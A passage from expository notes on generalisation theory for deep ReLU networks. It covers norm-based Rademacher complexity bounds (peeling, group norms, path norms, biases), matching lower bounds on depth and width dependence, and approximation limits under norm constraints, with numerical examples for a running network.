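The absolute value is there because $w_k$ may be negative, and removing it costs a factor of 2. Since $F_{j-1}$ contains the zero function, the supremum of $|z|$ is at most the supremum of $z$ plus that of $-z$, and the two have the same expectation because $-\sigma$ is distributed like $\sigma$. The contraction principle then removes relu, leaving the complexity of $F_{j-1}$ times $2M_j$. Repeating this for all $L-1$ hidden layers leaves a linear unit, and

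$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le2^{L-1}M_1M_2\cdots M_L\,B\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2D)}{m}}.$$

*Deep learning theory lecture notes* gives a short version of this proof, in which each layer forms convex combinations of the previous layer's functions and their negatives. This version starts from the $D$ coordinates without their negatives, so the input layer also contributes a factor of 2. For the running network, the factor in front of the norms is then $2^3\sqrt{2\ln100}\approx24$. Including the negatives in the finite set from the start reduces it to $2^2\sqrt{2\ln200}\approx13$, because the input layer's factor of 2 moves inside the logarithm, where it has much less effect.

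The factor of 2 comes from the asymmetry of relu. If the activation function satisfies $\phi(-t)=-\phi(t)$, as the hyperbolic tangent does, negating a unit's incoming weights negates its output. The absolute value then makes no difference, and Neyshabur and colleagues obtain a bound without this factor at any layer.

A small example shows that relu can increase complexity. Suppose a class contains the output vectors $(1,0,1)$ and $(0,1,1)$ on three examples. Half their difference is $(0.5,-0.5,0)$, which relu turns into $(0.5,0,0)$. With the signs $(1,1,-1)$, the signed sums of the two original vectors are both 0, but the signed sum of the new vector is 0.5. Adding the new vector to the class raises the expected largest absolute sum over random signs from 1.5 to 1.625. A proof that multiplies the complexity of an arbitrary class by a fixed constant at each layer therefore needs a constant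 above 1, so its bound must grow exponentially with depth. This is a limit on that method of proof and doesn't show that the complexity of deep networks itself grows exponentially.

### Group norms and the width of the network

Peeling works for Frobenius norms too, but it takes an extra argument to reduce a layer to its best unit. By Cauchy–Schwarz, removing the output layer leaves the Euclidean length of the vector $\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathrm{relu}(Wg(x_i))$, where $W$ is the last hidden layer's matrix and $g(x_i)$ is the vector that enters it. Let $w_k$ be the incoming weights of unit $k$. Because $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha t)=\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(t)$ for $\alpha\ge0$, we can take the length of $w_k$ outside:

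$$\left\|\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathrm{relu}(Wg(x_i))\right\|^2=\sum_k\|w_k\|^2\left(\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathrm{relu}\Bigl(\frac{w_k}{\|w_k\|}\cdot g(x_i)\Bigr)\right)^2.$$

The squared norms $\|w_k\|^2$ add up to the squared Frobenius norm. For a fixed Frobenius norm, the sum being bounded is largest when one unit has the best direction and all of the norm, and the other units have zero weights.

Neyshabur and colleagues treat both cases as examples of a group norm, which takes the ℓp norm of each unit's incoming weights and then the ℓq norm of the results over the units of the layer:

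$$\|W\|_{p,q}=\left(\sum_k\Bigl(\sum_l|W_{kl}|^p\Bigr)^{q/p}\right)^{1/q}.$$

The row ℓ1 norm has $p=1$ and $q=\infty$, where the outer sum becomes a maximum, and the Frobenius norm has $p=q=2$. Let $\Gamma$ be a limit on the product of the layers' group norms. For $1\le p<\infty$, their theorem states that

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\Gamma\left(2\,h^{\max(0,\,1-1/p-1/q)}\right)^{L-1}\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(\text{linear predictors with }\|w\|_p\le1).$$

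The bound does not depend on the width $h$ when $1/p+1/q\ge1$. Replacing one good unit in a layer with $h$ copies multiplies the layer's group norm by $h^{1/q}$. The next unit, whose ℓp norm is fixed, can spread its weights over the copies, which multiplies its output by $h^{1-1/p}$. Copying therefore helps only if $1-1/p$ exceeds $1/q$. Otherwise a single unit is at least as good, and more width does not help the network match the signs.

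| Norm limited in each layer | $p$ | $q$ | Width factor per hidden layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest ℓ1 norm of a unit's weights (row ℓ1) | 1 | ∞ | 1 |
| Frobenius norm | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Sum of all absolute weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Largest Euclidean norm of a unit's weights | 2 | ∞ | $\sqrt h$ |

In the last case, using 100 copies of a unit doesn't change the layer's norm, but an output unit that gives each copy a weight of 0.1 produces ten times the original unit's output. The running network has two hidden layers, so its width factor is 100.

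The theorem gives the same bound whether the limit is on each row's ℓ1 norm or on the sum of all absolute weights, although a limit on the sum is far stricter for a wide layer. In both cases the proof uses a layer with one active unit. Neyshabur and colleagues expect the class with the limited sum to be simpler, and regard the identical bounds as a weakness of their analysis.

The theorem also applies to weight decay. If the sum of squared weights over all $L$ layers is at most $s$, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means limits the product of the Frobenius norms to $(s/L)^{L/2}$. With relu, we can rescale the layers until their norms are equal without changing the function, so the two constraints allow the same functions. For three layers and $s=12$, the product is at most 8.

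### Peeling inside an exponential

Golowich and colleagues found a way to make the factors of 2 almost harmless. Instead of peeling the complexity itself, they first apply Jensen's inequality, as in the proof of Massart's lemma. For any $\lambda>0$,

$$m\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\mathbb E\sup_{f\in F}\exp\Bigl(\lambda\sum_i\sigma_if(x_i)\Bigr).$$

They then peel layers off the expression inside the logarithm. For a layer with Frobenius norm at most $M$ and any constant $c>0$, one step gives

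$$\mathbb E\sup_{g,W}\exp\Bigl(c\,\Bigl\|\sum_i\sigma_i\,\mathrm{relu}(Wg(x_i))\Bigr\|\Bigr)\le2\,\mathbb E\sup_g\exp\Bigl(cM\,\Bigl\|\sum_i\sigma_ig(x_i)\Bigr\|\Bigr).$$

The steps are almost the same as before, but the constants end up in different places. The layer reduces to its best unit, and the inequality $e^{|z|}\le e^z+e^{-z}$ removes the absolute value but introduces a factor of 2. A version of the contraction principle for exponentials, due to Ledoux and Talagrand, removes relu. The norm $M$ goes into the exponent, while the 2 stays in front of the expectation.

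After $L-1$ steps only the inputs are left. Write $\Pi_F$ for the product of the Frobenius norms and $Z$ for $\Pi_F\|\sum_i\sigma_ix_i\|$, so that

$$m\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\bigl(2^{L-1}\,\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda Z}\bigr).$$

Let $r=\Pi_F\sqrt{\sum_i\|x_i\|^2}$. The mean of $Z$ is at most $r$, by the calculation for linear predictors. Flipping one sign changes $Z$ by at most $2\Pi_F\|x_i\|$, and the exponential bound behind McDiarmid's inequality then gives $\mathbb E\,e^{\lambda(Z-\mathbb EZ)}\le e^{\lambda^2r^2/2}$. Therefore

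$$m\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le r+\frac{(L-1)\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda r^2}{2}.$$

The last two terms are the ones from the proof of Massart's lemma, with $2^{L-1}$ in place of the number of vectors. Their minimum is $r\sqrt{2(L-1)\ln2}$. In effect, each hidden layer doubles the size of a finite set, and the lemma's bound depends only on the square root of the logarithm of that size. Golowich and colleagues state the result with $L$ in place of $L-1$. For inputs of length at most 1 it reads

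$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\frac{\Pi_F\bigl(1+\sqrt{2L\ln2}\bigr)}{\sqrt m}.$$

At $L=2$ this is slightly worse than ordinary peeling, with a factor of 2.7 compared with $2^{L-1}=2$. It is better at $L=3$ (3.0 compared with 4), $L=10$ (4.7 compared with 512) and $L=20$ (6.3 compared with more than 500,000).

Golowich and colleagues considered using a function that grows faster than the exponential to reduce the dependence on depth further. However, the last step of the proof requires a bound on the expected value of the function at $Z$, which is difficult to get for such functions.

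A different change to the last step does help a little. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* credits Ziwei Ji with observing that another concentration inequality gives a bound in which the depth factor multiplies only the spectral norm of the input matrix, while the Frobenius norm appears without that factor. If the 60,000 inputs have length 1 and spread evenly over 100 directions, the spectral norm is 24.5 and the Frobenius norm is 245. The depth factor is larger, roughly $\sqrt{128L\ln2}$, which cancels most of the gain, so the bound for the running network falls by about 13%.

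### Values for the running network

If each of the three layers has Frobenius norm 2, then $\Pi_F=8$ and the complexity bound is 0.10. If every training example also has a margin of at least 1, the error rate is at most $2\times0.10+0.020=0.22$. This bound is useful, and the covers gave no comparable bound for a network with 20,100 unrestricted real weights.

However, the limit on the weights is severe. If a hidden layer's 10,000 weights are equal in size and have a Frobenius norm of 2, each has size only 0.02. Relu networks are commonly initialised by drawing each weight at random with mean zero and variance 2 divided by the number of incoming weights, so that signals keep roughly the same length from layer to layer. Here the variance is $2/100$ and the typical weight is 0.14. The Frobenius norms are then about 14.1, 14.1 and 1.41, their product is 283, and the bound is 3.5, which is vacuous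 even before training.

Most of that excess comes from assuming the worst case at each layer. For an input of length 1, the output of this random network is typically about 0.14, whereas the norm product allows outputs up to 283. *Deep learning theory lecture notes* likewise criticizes peeling proofs in general for doing nothing to coordinate the behaviour of adjacent layers.

The example also qualifies the claim that Frobenius bounds don't depend on width. The formula doesn't contain the width $h$, but the norms depend on it at this initialisation, since a hidden layer of $h$ units has a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt{2h}$. Doubling the width of both hidden layers doubles the product of the norms and raises the bound from 3.5 to 7.0.

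Whether the Frobenius bound or the spectrally normalised bound of Bartlett and colleagues is smaller depends on depth. Suppose the hidden-layer matrices all have entries of 0.1 with random signs, so each has a Frobenius norm of 10 and a spectral norm of about 2, and the output layer has norm 1. With two hidden layers, the quantity that multiplies $1/\sqrt m$ is about 300 in the Frobenius bound and 600 in the spectral bound, even without the spectral bound's constants and logarithms. With three hidden layers, the values are about 3,400 and 2,200, respectively. With ten, the Frobenius value is about 30,000 times the spectral value. The Frobenius bound grows faster with depth because the spread of each matrix's singular values contributes a factor to a product over layers, rather than a term to a sum as in the spectral bound.

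### The ℓ1 version

The same argument works for row ℓ1 norms. It doesn't even need $\mathrm{relu}(\alpha t)=\alpha\,\mathrm{relu}(t)$, because the limit already applies to each unit separately, and so it covers any 1-Lipschitz activation function that is zero at zero. What remains after peeling is the largest absolute input coordinate of $\sum_i\sigma_ix_i$, and the proof finishes exactly like that of Massart's lemma. With $\Pi_1$ for the product of the row ℓ1 norms, Golowich and colleagues state the bound

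$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le\frac{2B\,\Pi_1\sqrt{L+1+\ln D}}{\sqrt m}.$$

The constant is larger than it needs to be, because the published proof drops a factor of one half from the exponent. Keeping it, and counting the factors of 2 exactly, gives

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le B\,\Pi_1\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2^LD)}{m}}.$$

This is Massart's lemma for $2^LD$ vectors, and at $L=1$ it is the bound for a linear unit. For the running network it equals $0.015B\,\Pi_1$, compared with $0.024B\,\Pi_1$ for the published formula and $0.053B\,\Pi_1$ for ordinary peeling.

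The next table compares the Frobenius and ℓ1 bounds for three choices of hidden-layer matrix, with all output weights equal to 0.1. Each bound applies to the class of networks whose norms are no larger than those of the network described. The ℓ1 bound appears twice, once for inputs that may have a coordinate as large as 1 and once for inputs whose coordinates are all $\pm0.1$.

| Both hidden-layer matrices | $\Pi_F$ | Frobenius bound | $\Pi_1$ | ℓ1 bound, $B=1$ | ℓ1 bound, $B=0.1$ |
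|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 100 | 1.24 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Every entry 0.01 | 1 | 0.012 | 10 | 0.15 | 0.015 |
| Entries 0.1 with random signs | 100 | 1.24 | 1,000 | 14.9 | 1.49 |

The ℓ1 bound is much better for the identity, where each unit has only one incoming connection. For the third matrix, which looks most like a layer at random initialisation, all three bounds are vacuous.

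### Biases

The networks so far have no biases. Xu and Wang (2018), in *Understanding Weight Normalized Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units*, show that biases are more than a technicality, because a limit on the product of norms no longer controls anything once hidden layers have them. Their example is a network with one input and two hidden units:

$$f(x)=1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x)-\mathrm{relu}(-1-x).$$

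If we divide every weight and bias in the first layer by 100 and multiply everything in the last layer by 100, the relu terms and the product of the norms stay the same, but the constant 1 becomes 100. Since 100 could be any positive number, the class contains functions with arbitrarily large constants added to them, and its complexity is infinite.

The remedy is to limit each layer separately. One can then treat a bias as a weight on an extra hidden unit whose output is always 1. Each layer needs a weight of 1 to pass this constant on, which leaves a row ℓ1 norm of 1 unchanged but raises a Frobenius norm of 1 to $\sqrt2$. Over $L$ layers, this increase reintroduces an exponential factor of about $2^{L/2}$. Xu and Wang avoid this factor by separating the biases from the other weights inside the exponential. For Frobenius norms of 1, including biases, their bound grows like $L^{3/2}$, compared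 with $\sqrt L$ for networks without biases. Their argument covers all group norms, and the bound does not depend on the width when $1/p+1/q\ge1$.

### The path norm

A product of layer norms can be large for reasons unrelated to the function the network computes. Suppose one hidden unit has an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and another has an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000. The network computes the zero function, but the product of its layers' maximum row ℓ1 norms is a million.

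Neyshabur and colleagues introduced the path norm to deal with this. With three layers, the sum over paths is

$$\phi(W)=\sum_{i,j,k}|W_3[1,k]|\,|W_2[k,j]|\,|W_1[j,i]|$$

In the example above, every path contains a zero weight, so the path norm is 0. The running network has $100\times100\times100$ paths, but we can compute its path norm without listing them. If we replace each weight by its absolute value and feed in a vector of all ones, the output before clipping is the path norm.

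The path norm also stays the same when we multiply a single unit's incoming weights by $\alpha>0$ and divide its outgoing weights by $\alpha$, because every path through the unit contains one incoming and one outgoing weight. This usually changes the product of the layers' norms, but rescaling every unit in a layer by the same $\alpha$ does not.

The path norm is never larger than the product of the row ℓ1 norms, and rescaling can make the two equal. Start at the first hidden layer and divide each unit's incoming weights by their ℓ1 norm, multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Then do the same for the next layer. (If a unit's incoming weights are all zero, set its outgoing weights to zero too.) At the end every hidden unit has an ℓ1 norm of 1, so the whole path norm has moved into the output layer. A network with path norm $\phi$ therefore computes the same function as some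 network whose row ℓ1 norms multiply to $\phi$, and every bound for row ℓ1 norms carries over:

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\le B\,\phi\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln(2^LD)}{m}}.$$

The original bound of Neyshabur and colleagues had a factor of $2^{L-1}$, which came from ordinary peeling. Barron and Klusowski later proved a bound that depends on the square root of the depth.

For the running network at random initialisation, the path norm is about 1,400, and the product of the row ℓ1 norms is about 2,000. The gap is modest because random rows all have similar norms. With input coordinates of $\pm0.1$, the path-norm bound is 2.1, which is somewhat better than the 3.5 from Frobenius norms but still vacuous. If a coordinate can reach 1, the path-norm bound is 21.

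Another version of the path norm squares the weights and takes the square root of the final sum. For the same random network it is only 2.8. But this version corresponds to a limit on the Euclidean norm of each unit's weights, for which the theorem on group norms has a width factor of $\sqrt h$ per hidden layer. Multiplying by two such factors gives 283, the product of the Frobenius norms.

The link to row norms also shows that penalising the path norm gives no reason to reuse features, although many people consider reuse a main advantage of deep networks. If a hidden unit feeds several units in the next layer, we can give each of them its own copy of that unit and everything beneath it without changing the function or the path norm. Neyshabur and colleagues conclude that any function has a network with the smallest possible path norm in which no hidden unit has more than one outgoing connection.

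A smaller path norm may still be useful during training. Neyshabur (2017), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, describes Path-SGD, which approximates steepest descent with the size of each step measured by the path norm instead of the usual Euclidean distance. On several benchmarks, it led to lower test error than ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

### Skip connections, pooling and several outputs

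Most networks in use differ from a simple stack of fully connected layers. They may have skip connections, which pass a unit's output over one or more layers, and pooling units, which return the largest or the average of several inputs. Row norms are hard to combine across such connections, but a path is well defined in any network without cycles. Neyshabur and colleagues' bound already allowed skip connections. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extends the theory to pooling, biases and any number of outputs, though not to the attention mechanism of language models.

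They treat a bias as a weight on a connection from an extra input that always equals 1. Multiplying the last layer by 100, as in Xu and Wang's example, also multiplies the path from the last layer's bias by 100, so a limit on the path norm prevents the constants from growing without bound.

For a plain relu network with $d$ outputs and input coordinates of at most 1, and a 1-Lipschitz loss, their theorem bounds the expected generalisation gap by

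$$\frac{4\phi}{\sqrt m}\sqrt{L\ln3+\ln(3Dd)},$$

where $\phi$ is the largest path norm in the class. For the running network this is $0.049\phi$. Doubling the complexity bound above gives $0.030\phi$, so the general theorem loses less than a factor of two on this simple case.

The proof again peels inside an exponential, but a network with skip connections has no well-defined layers, so Gonon and colleagues remove units instead. At each step they group the units by whether they apply relu, pooling or nothing, which changes the 2 in the original argument to a 3, or to a slightly larger number if there is pooling. A limit on the path norm still allows individual weights to be arbitrarily large or small, so before peeling they rescale each unit so that its incoming weights have an ℓ1 norm of 1.

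Max-pooling adds a factor for the number of inputs to each pooling unit, which again ends up inside the logarithm. The general theorem includes this factor at every layer, even if only one layer has pooling. ResNet-152, an image classifier with 152 layers, has a single max-pooling layer, and counting the factor only once roughly halves the multiplier on the path norm, from about 24 to 13.

That saving is small compared with the path norms of trained image classifiers, which can be extremely large. Gonon and colleagues point out that the sum counts every path as if it were active for every input. A relu unit that outputs zero blocks all the paths through it, and a max-pooling unit with nine inputs passes only the paths from one of them. They suggest that a bound weighting each path by how often it is active could be much smaller, but they do not prove such a bound.

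## How much dependence on depth, width and norm is unavoidable

An upper bound may grow with depth or width because larger networks are more flexible, or only because the proof is loose. Lower bounds can distinguish these cases. The most direct ones show that a class can fit arbitrary labels. A class shatters a set of points with margin $\varepsilon$ if, for every division of the points into two groups, some function in the class is at least $\varepsilon$ above a fixed threshold on one group and at least $\varepsilon$ below it on the other. The labels of some shattered points then give no information about the rest, so a learner that must work for every distribution needs roughly as many examples as the largest number of points the class can shatter.

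### One hidden unit per point

Neyshabur and colleagues shatter $n$ points whose coordinates are all $\pm1$, using only about $D=\log_2n$ inputs. Each point $x_k$ gets its own hidden unit, whose incoming weights are the coordinates of $x_k$ and whose bias is $-(D-1)$. The product $x_k\cdot x$ is $D$ at $x=x_k$ and at most $D-2$ at every other point, so the unit outputs 1 at its own point and 0 elsewhere. The output unit then gives each hidden unit a weight of $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the label we want. (The published proof leaves the bias implicit. In deeper networks, relu would also erase the negative outputs, so the weights should be 1 and 0, with a threshold of $\frac12$.)

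The output layer contributes $n^{1/p}$ to the product of group norms and the $n$ hidden units contribute $n^{1/q}$, so the product is $n^{1/p+1/q}$, up to a factor that depends only on $D$ and so grows logarithmically with $n$. For Frobenius norms and row ℓ1 norms the exponent is 1, so a network with norm product $\Gamma$ can shatter about $\Gamma$ points.

If every layer has norm 2, then $\Gamma=2^L$, so the number of points grows exponentially with depth. Limiting each layer's norm separately, or the sum of squared weights, cannot prevent this. Ordinary peeling adds another factor of 2 per layer, but for Frobenius and row ℓ1 norms this factor comes only from the proof, since peeling inside an exponential avoids it.

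When $1/p+1/q<1$, no bound that ignores width can hold. If we replace the shattering network's output unit with $h$ hidden copies and average them, the predictions stay the same, but the norm product changes by a factor of $h^{1/p+1/q-1}$. This factor is below 1, so a wide enough network can shatter any number of points with an arbitrarily small norm product.

If we limit the Euclidean norm of each unit's weights, this construction accounts for all but one of the upper bound's factors of $\sqrt h$. For the running network, it accounts for a factor of 10 out of 100.

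### Why norms multiply, and why spectral norms are not enough

A network with one unit per layer multiplies its input by the product of its weights. If all $m$ inputs equal 1, the network correlates best with random signs when this product is as large as possible and has the same sign as their sum. The complexity is then about $0.8\,\Pi/\sqrt m$, where $\Pi$ is the limit on the norm product. The spectral, Frobenius and row ℓ1 norms of a single-entry matrix are equal, so any upper bound based on limits on these norms must contain their product. For three layers of norm 2, the lower bound is 0.026, about a quarter of the upper bound of 0.10 from Frobenius norms.

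Golowich and colleagues extend this to Schatten norms and show that width can matter too. If layer $j$ has Schatten $p$-norm at most $M_j$ and inputs have length at most 1, then for some sample

$$\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)\ge c\,\frac{M_1M_2\cdots M_L}{\sqrt m}\,h^{\max(0,\,1/2-1/p)},$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. With only spectral norms limited ($p=\infty$), the width factor is $\sqrt h$, or 10 for 100 units. With Frobenius norms ($p=2$), it disappears.

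The proof uses $h$ inputs, each along a different coordinate axis and each repeated $m/h$ times. The first weight matrix is diagonal, so each diagonal weight controls the output on one group of identical inputs. The random signs in a group add up to about $\sqrt{m/h}$ in absolute value, and a spectral norm of 1 allows all $h$ diagonal weights to equal 1, so the total is of order $h\sqrt{m/h}=\sqrt{mh}$. With a Frobenius norm of 1, diagonal weights of equal size could be at most $1/\sqrt h$, and the total would be of order $\sqrt m$.

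This result has two limitations. First, the construction uses an activation function that returns the largest coordinate of its input, whereas relu acts on each coordinate separately. Second, a large Rademacher complexity does not always mean that learning is hard. For example, clipping the output of the one-unit network to $[-1,1]$ reduces its complexity from 0.026 to 0.003.

*The Sample Complexity of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2022) illustrates the second gap with linear predictors. On $m$ examples, the complexity of predictors with weight norm at most $M$ is of order $M/\sqrt m$, which suggests that accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes about $(M/\varepsilon)^2$ examples. But in input dimension $D$, such predictors can shatter only about $\min(D,(M/\varepsilon)^2)$ points with margin $\varepsilon$. With $D=100$, $M=120$ and $\varepsilon=1$, the suggested number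 of examples is about 14,400, but the predictors can shatter only about 100 points.

### Networks with one hidden layer

Vardi and colleagues close both gaps for relu networks with one hidden layer and a single output. Let the hidden layer have spectral norm at most $s$, the output weights have Euclidean norm at most $b$, and the inputs have length at most 1. If there are enough inputs, the class can shatter

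$$c\,\frac{(bs)^2h}{\varepsilon^2}$$

points with margin $\varepsilon$, provided this number exceeds a constant times $1+s^2+h$. So even for bounded losses, limits on spectral norms cannot give a bound that is independent of width.

The reason is that relu can undo cancellation between weights. A 100 by 100 matrix with random entries $\pm0.1$ has spectral norm about 2, because positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Replacing every entry by its absolute value raises the spectral norm to 10. Since $\mathrm{relu}(t)=(t+|t|)/2$, part of this increase remains in a relu network.

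If the hidden layer has Frobenius norm at most $B$, about $(bB/\varepsilon)^2$ examples suffice, up to logarithmic factors, for any 1-Lipschitz activation function that is zero at zero. A matrix with $h$ rows and spectral norm $s$ can have a squared Frobenius norm as large as $s^2h$, and substituting this for $B^2$ gives the number of points in the lower bound. The Frobenius norm is therefore close to the right measure for networks with one hidden layer and many inputs.

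The answer is less clear when the input dimension $D$ is small. Vardi and colleagues show that networks with bounded Frobenius norm can shatter about $\min(hD,\,bB\sqrt D/\varepsilon)$ points, ignoring logarithms. For $D=h=100$ and $bB/\varepsilon=1{,}000$, this is 10,000 points, while the upper bound is a million examples. They did not know which bound was closer to the truth. When $D$ is fixed, limiting only the spectral norms does give a width-free bound, through the network's Lipschitz constant, but it shrinks only like $m^{-1/D}$.

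Spectral norms can also suffice if the activation function is smooth. Vardi and colleagues prove a width-free bound for activation functions with a rapidly converging power series, including a smoothed relu with a sharpness parameter $r$. As $r$ grows, the function approaches relu and the bound quickly worsens. For $b=1$ and $s=2$, the required sample size is about $(120/\varepsilon)^2$ at $r=1$ and $(4\times10^7/\varepsilon)^2$ at $r=2$.

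Convolutional layers are another exception, since they apply the same small set of weights to many patches of the input. With a linear output layer, the sample size is at most $2k(bs/\varepsilon)^2$, where $k$ is the largest number of patches that share an input coordinate. If a max-pooling unit replaces the output layer, the bound gains a factor of $\ln h$, and a matching lower bound shows that this factor cannot be removed.

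### Is the dependence on depth real?

Golowich and colleagues give a simple reason to doubt the factor of $\sqrt L$ in their own bound. Consider an "ultra-thin" network whose layers each have one relu unit:

$$x\mapsto\mathrm{relu}\bigl(w_L\,\mathrm{relu}(\cdots w_2\,\mathrm{relu}(w_1\cdot x))\bigr).$$

If the product of the norms is at most $M$, this class equals the class of single units $\mathrm{relu}(w\cdot x)$ with $\|w\|\le M$. Its complexity is at most $M/\sqrt m$ at any depth, but the peeling bound grows like $\sqrt L$.

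They show that something similar happens in wider networks. Each layer's Frobenius norm is at least its spectral norm, so if the product of the Frobenius norms is at most 100 times the product of the spectral norms, at least one of the first 50 layers has a ratio of Frobenius norm to spectral norm of at most $100^{1/50}\approx1.10$. The Euclidean norm of that matrix's other singular values is then at most 45% of its largest singular value, so the matrix is close to a rank-1 matrix.

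If we replace one layer's weight matrix with a rank-1 matrix, the later layers depend on the input only through a single number. The network is then a shallower network with one output, followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable. Such functions add little complexity, since we can approximate them on a grid by recording whether they rise, fall or stay level at each step.

The remaining choice is how many layers, $r$, to search for the nearly rank-1 matrix. Searching more layers reduces the approximation error, which is of order $1/\sqrt r$, but leaves a deeper network with a complexity of order $\sqrt{r/m}$. The two balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt m$. With margin threshold $\gamma$ and up to a constant, the complexity of the losses is at most

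$$\frac{\Pi_F}{\gamma}\min\left\{\frac{(\ln m)^{3/4}\sqrt{\ln(\Pi_F/\Pi_{\min})}}{m^{1/4}},\;\sqrt{\frac Lm}\right\},$$

where $\Pi_F$ is the limit on the product of Frobenius norms and $\Pi_{\min}$ is a lower limit on the product of spectral norms. Any logarithm below 1 counts as 1.

The first term doesn't contain the depth, but it shrinks only like $m^{-1/4}$. With 60,000 examples, ignoring constants, it is smaller than the second term only for networks with more than about 8,900 layers. Applying the same method to the spectrally normalised bound of Bartlett and colleagues gives a rate of $m^{-1/8}$ under Frobenius-norm limits.

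It also assumes that $\Pi_F$ stays bounded as depth increases. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of at least 2, then $\Pi_F$ is at least $2^L$ and the bound grows exponentially with depth. Golowich and colleagues call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice". Their result shows that depth need not matter when the norms are tightly controlled, but not whether the factor of $\sqrt L$ is necessary at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt m$.

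Magen and Shamir (2023), in *Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks*, extend the idea from rank 1 to higher ranks, and need much weaker assumptions. A first-layer matrix with Frobenius norm at most $B$ is within $\varepsilon$, in spectral norm, of one with rank at most $B^2/\varepsilon^2$. If the later layers' spectral norms multiply to at most $\lambda$, they compute a $\lambda$-Lipschitz function of that many variables. This gives a sufficient sample size of

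$$m=\left(\frac{\lambda B}{\varepsilon}\right)^{c\lambda^2B^2/\varepsilon^2},$$

with no dependence on depth or width and no Frobenius limit beyond the first layer. The price is enormous. For $B=2$, $\lambda=4$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the formula gives about $10^{308}$ examples even with $c=1$. Magen and Shamir prove that an exponential sample size is necessary if an arbitrary Lipschitz function may follow the first layer. Relu layers are a special case and may need far fewer examples.

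### Distance from initialisation

Training starts from random weights, so the distance $\|W-W_0\|_F$ from the initial matrix $W_0$ may be much smaller than the norm of $W$. Centring the allowed ball at $W_0$ instead of at zero does not change the complexity of linear predictors with one output, but Magen and Shamir show that it can for matrices. For any $m$ and any $\varepsilon$ up to $\frac14$, there are a matrix $W_0$ of spectral norm $2\sqrt2\,\varepsilon$ and a fixed 1-Lipschitz function $f$ such that the functions $f(Wx)$ with $\|W-W_0\|_F\le1$ shatter $m$ points.

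Their construction works like a lookup table. The vector $W_0x_i$ encodes the index $i$. The change from $W_0$ to $W$ adds a second part, which is the same for every point and encodes the whole list of labels. The function $f$ then outputs the $i$-th label. This takes $m+1$ inputs and $2m$ units, so a bound in terms of the distance from $W_0$ must also depend on size or restrict $f$. The bound of Bartlett and colleagues, which also uses reference matrices, avoids this problem because it measures the change in a stronger norm.

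In a variant of the construction with a convex $f$, uniform convergence fails, but stochastic gradient descent can learn the corresponding prediction problem from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples.

Activation functions that act on each unit separately cannot look up labels so easily. For one hidden layer with a 1-Lipschitz activation function, $\|W_0\|\le B_0$ and $B\ge2$, Magen and Shamir prove that a sample size of order

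$$\frac{\bigl(1+b\,(B_0+(1+\mu)B(1+B_0))\bigr)^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

is enough, up to logarithms. Here $\mu$ limits how quickly the slope of the activation function can change. The slope of relu jumps at zero, so the theorem does not cover it, and they left open whether a similar bound holds. Some dependence on $B_0$ is necessary. If $W_0$ is $B_0$ times the identity and the activation function is linear, the output weights alone can produce every linear predictor of norm up to $bB_0$.

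### What small norms rule out

A small norm product tightens the bound on the generalisation gap, but it also limits which functions a network can approximate. Maiale, Trofimova and De Marinis (2025), in *Approximation bounds for norm constrained deep neural networks*, prove such a limit from an upper bound on Rademacher complexity. Let $K$ be the maximum allowed product of row ℓ1 norms, with biases included and each hidden layer contributing a factor of at least 1. The target functions have $D$ inputs between 0 and 1 and smoothness $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ they are bounded 1-Lipschitz functions, and larger values of $\alpha$ also require bounded higher derivatives.

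The proof places a grid of $N^D$ points in the input space and puts a small bump at each point, pointing up or down. Smoothness limits the bump height to about $N^{-\alpha}$. We can choose at least $2^{N^D/4}$ of the up-down patterns so that any two differ at an eighth or more of the points. If networks could approximate all the corresponding functions to within a small fraction of the bump height, their output vectors on the grid would also be far apart.

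A class with low Rademacher complexity cannot have that many well-separated output vectors. By an inequality due to Sudakov, the logarithm of their number is at most of order $N^D\,\hat{\mathfrak R}_S(F)^2/N^{-2\alpha}$. Peeling inside an exponential bounds the squared complexity on $N^D$ points by about $K^2L/N^D$, so the grid size cancels and

$$N^D\lesssim K^2L\,N^{2\alpha}.$$

A finer grid would violate this inequality. For $D>2\alpha$, some target function must therefore be at a distance of at least order

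$$(K^2L)^{-\alpha/(D-2\alpha)}$$

from every network in the class, however wide. For Lipschitz functions of 100 inputs the exponent is $-1/98$. At fixed depth, $K$ must grow by a factor of about $6\times10^{14}$ to halve this lower bound.

Jiao, Wang and Yang had proved the same rate for ReLU networks in 2023. For general activation functions, Maiale and colleagues treat a logarithm of the grid size as a constant, so their rate probably needs a logarithmic correction. They also state an upper bound on the error, but the network they choose in the proof may exceed the limits on width and norm. The factor $L$ in the lower bound comes from the complexity bound, so a complexity bound without it would give a stronger lower bound.

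How well networks with a given norm budget can do is a separate question. Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, construct relu networks whose Frobenius norms, adjusted for biases, multiply to at most $K$. Their approximation error is of order

$$K^{-2\alpha/(2+DL)},$$

with a depth $L$ that grows only logarithmically with $D$. For Lipschitz functions of 100 inputs, $L$ is 17 and the exponent is $-1/851$. The bump argument also works with Frobenius norms and gives an exponent of $-1/49$ at fixed depth, so there is a wide gap between what is known to be possible and what is known to be impossible.

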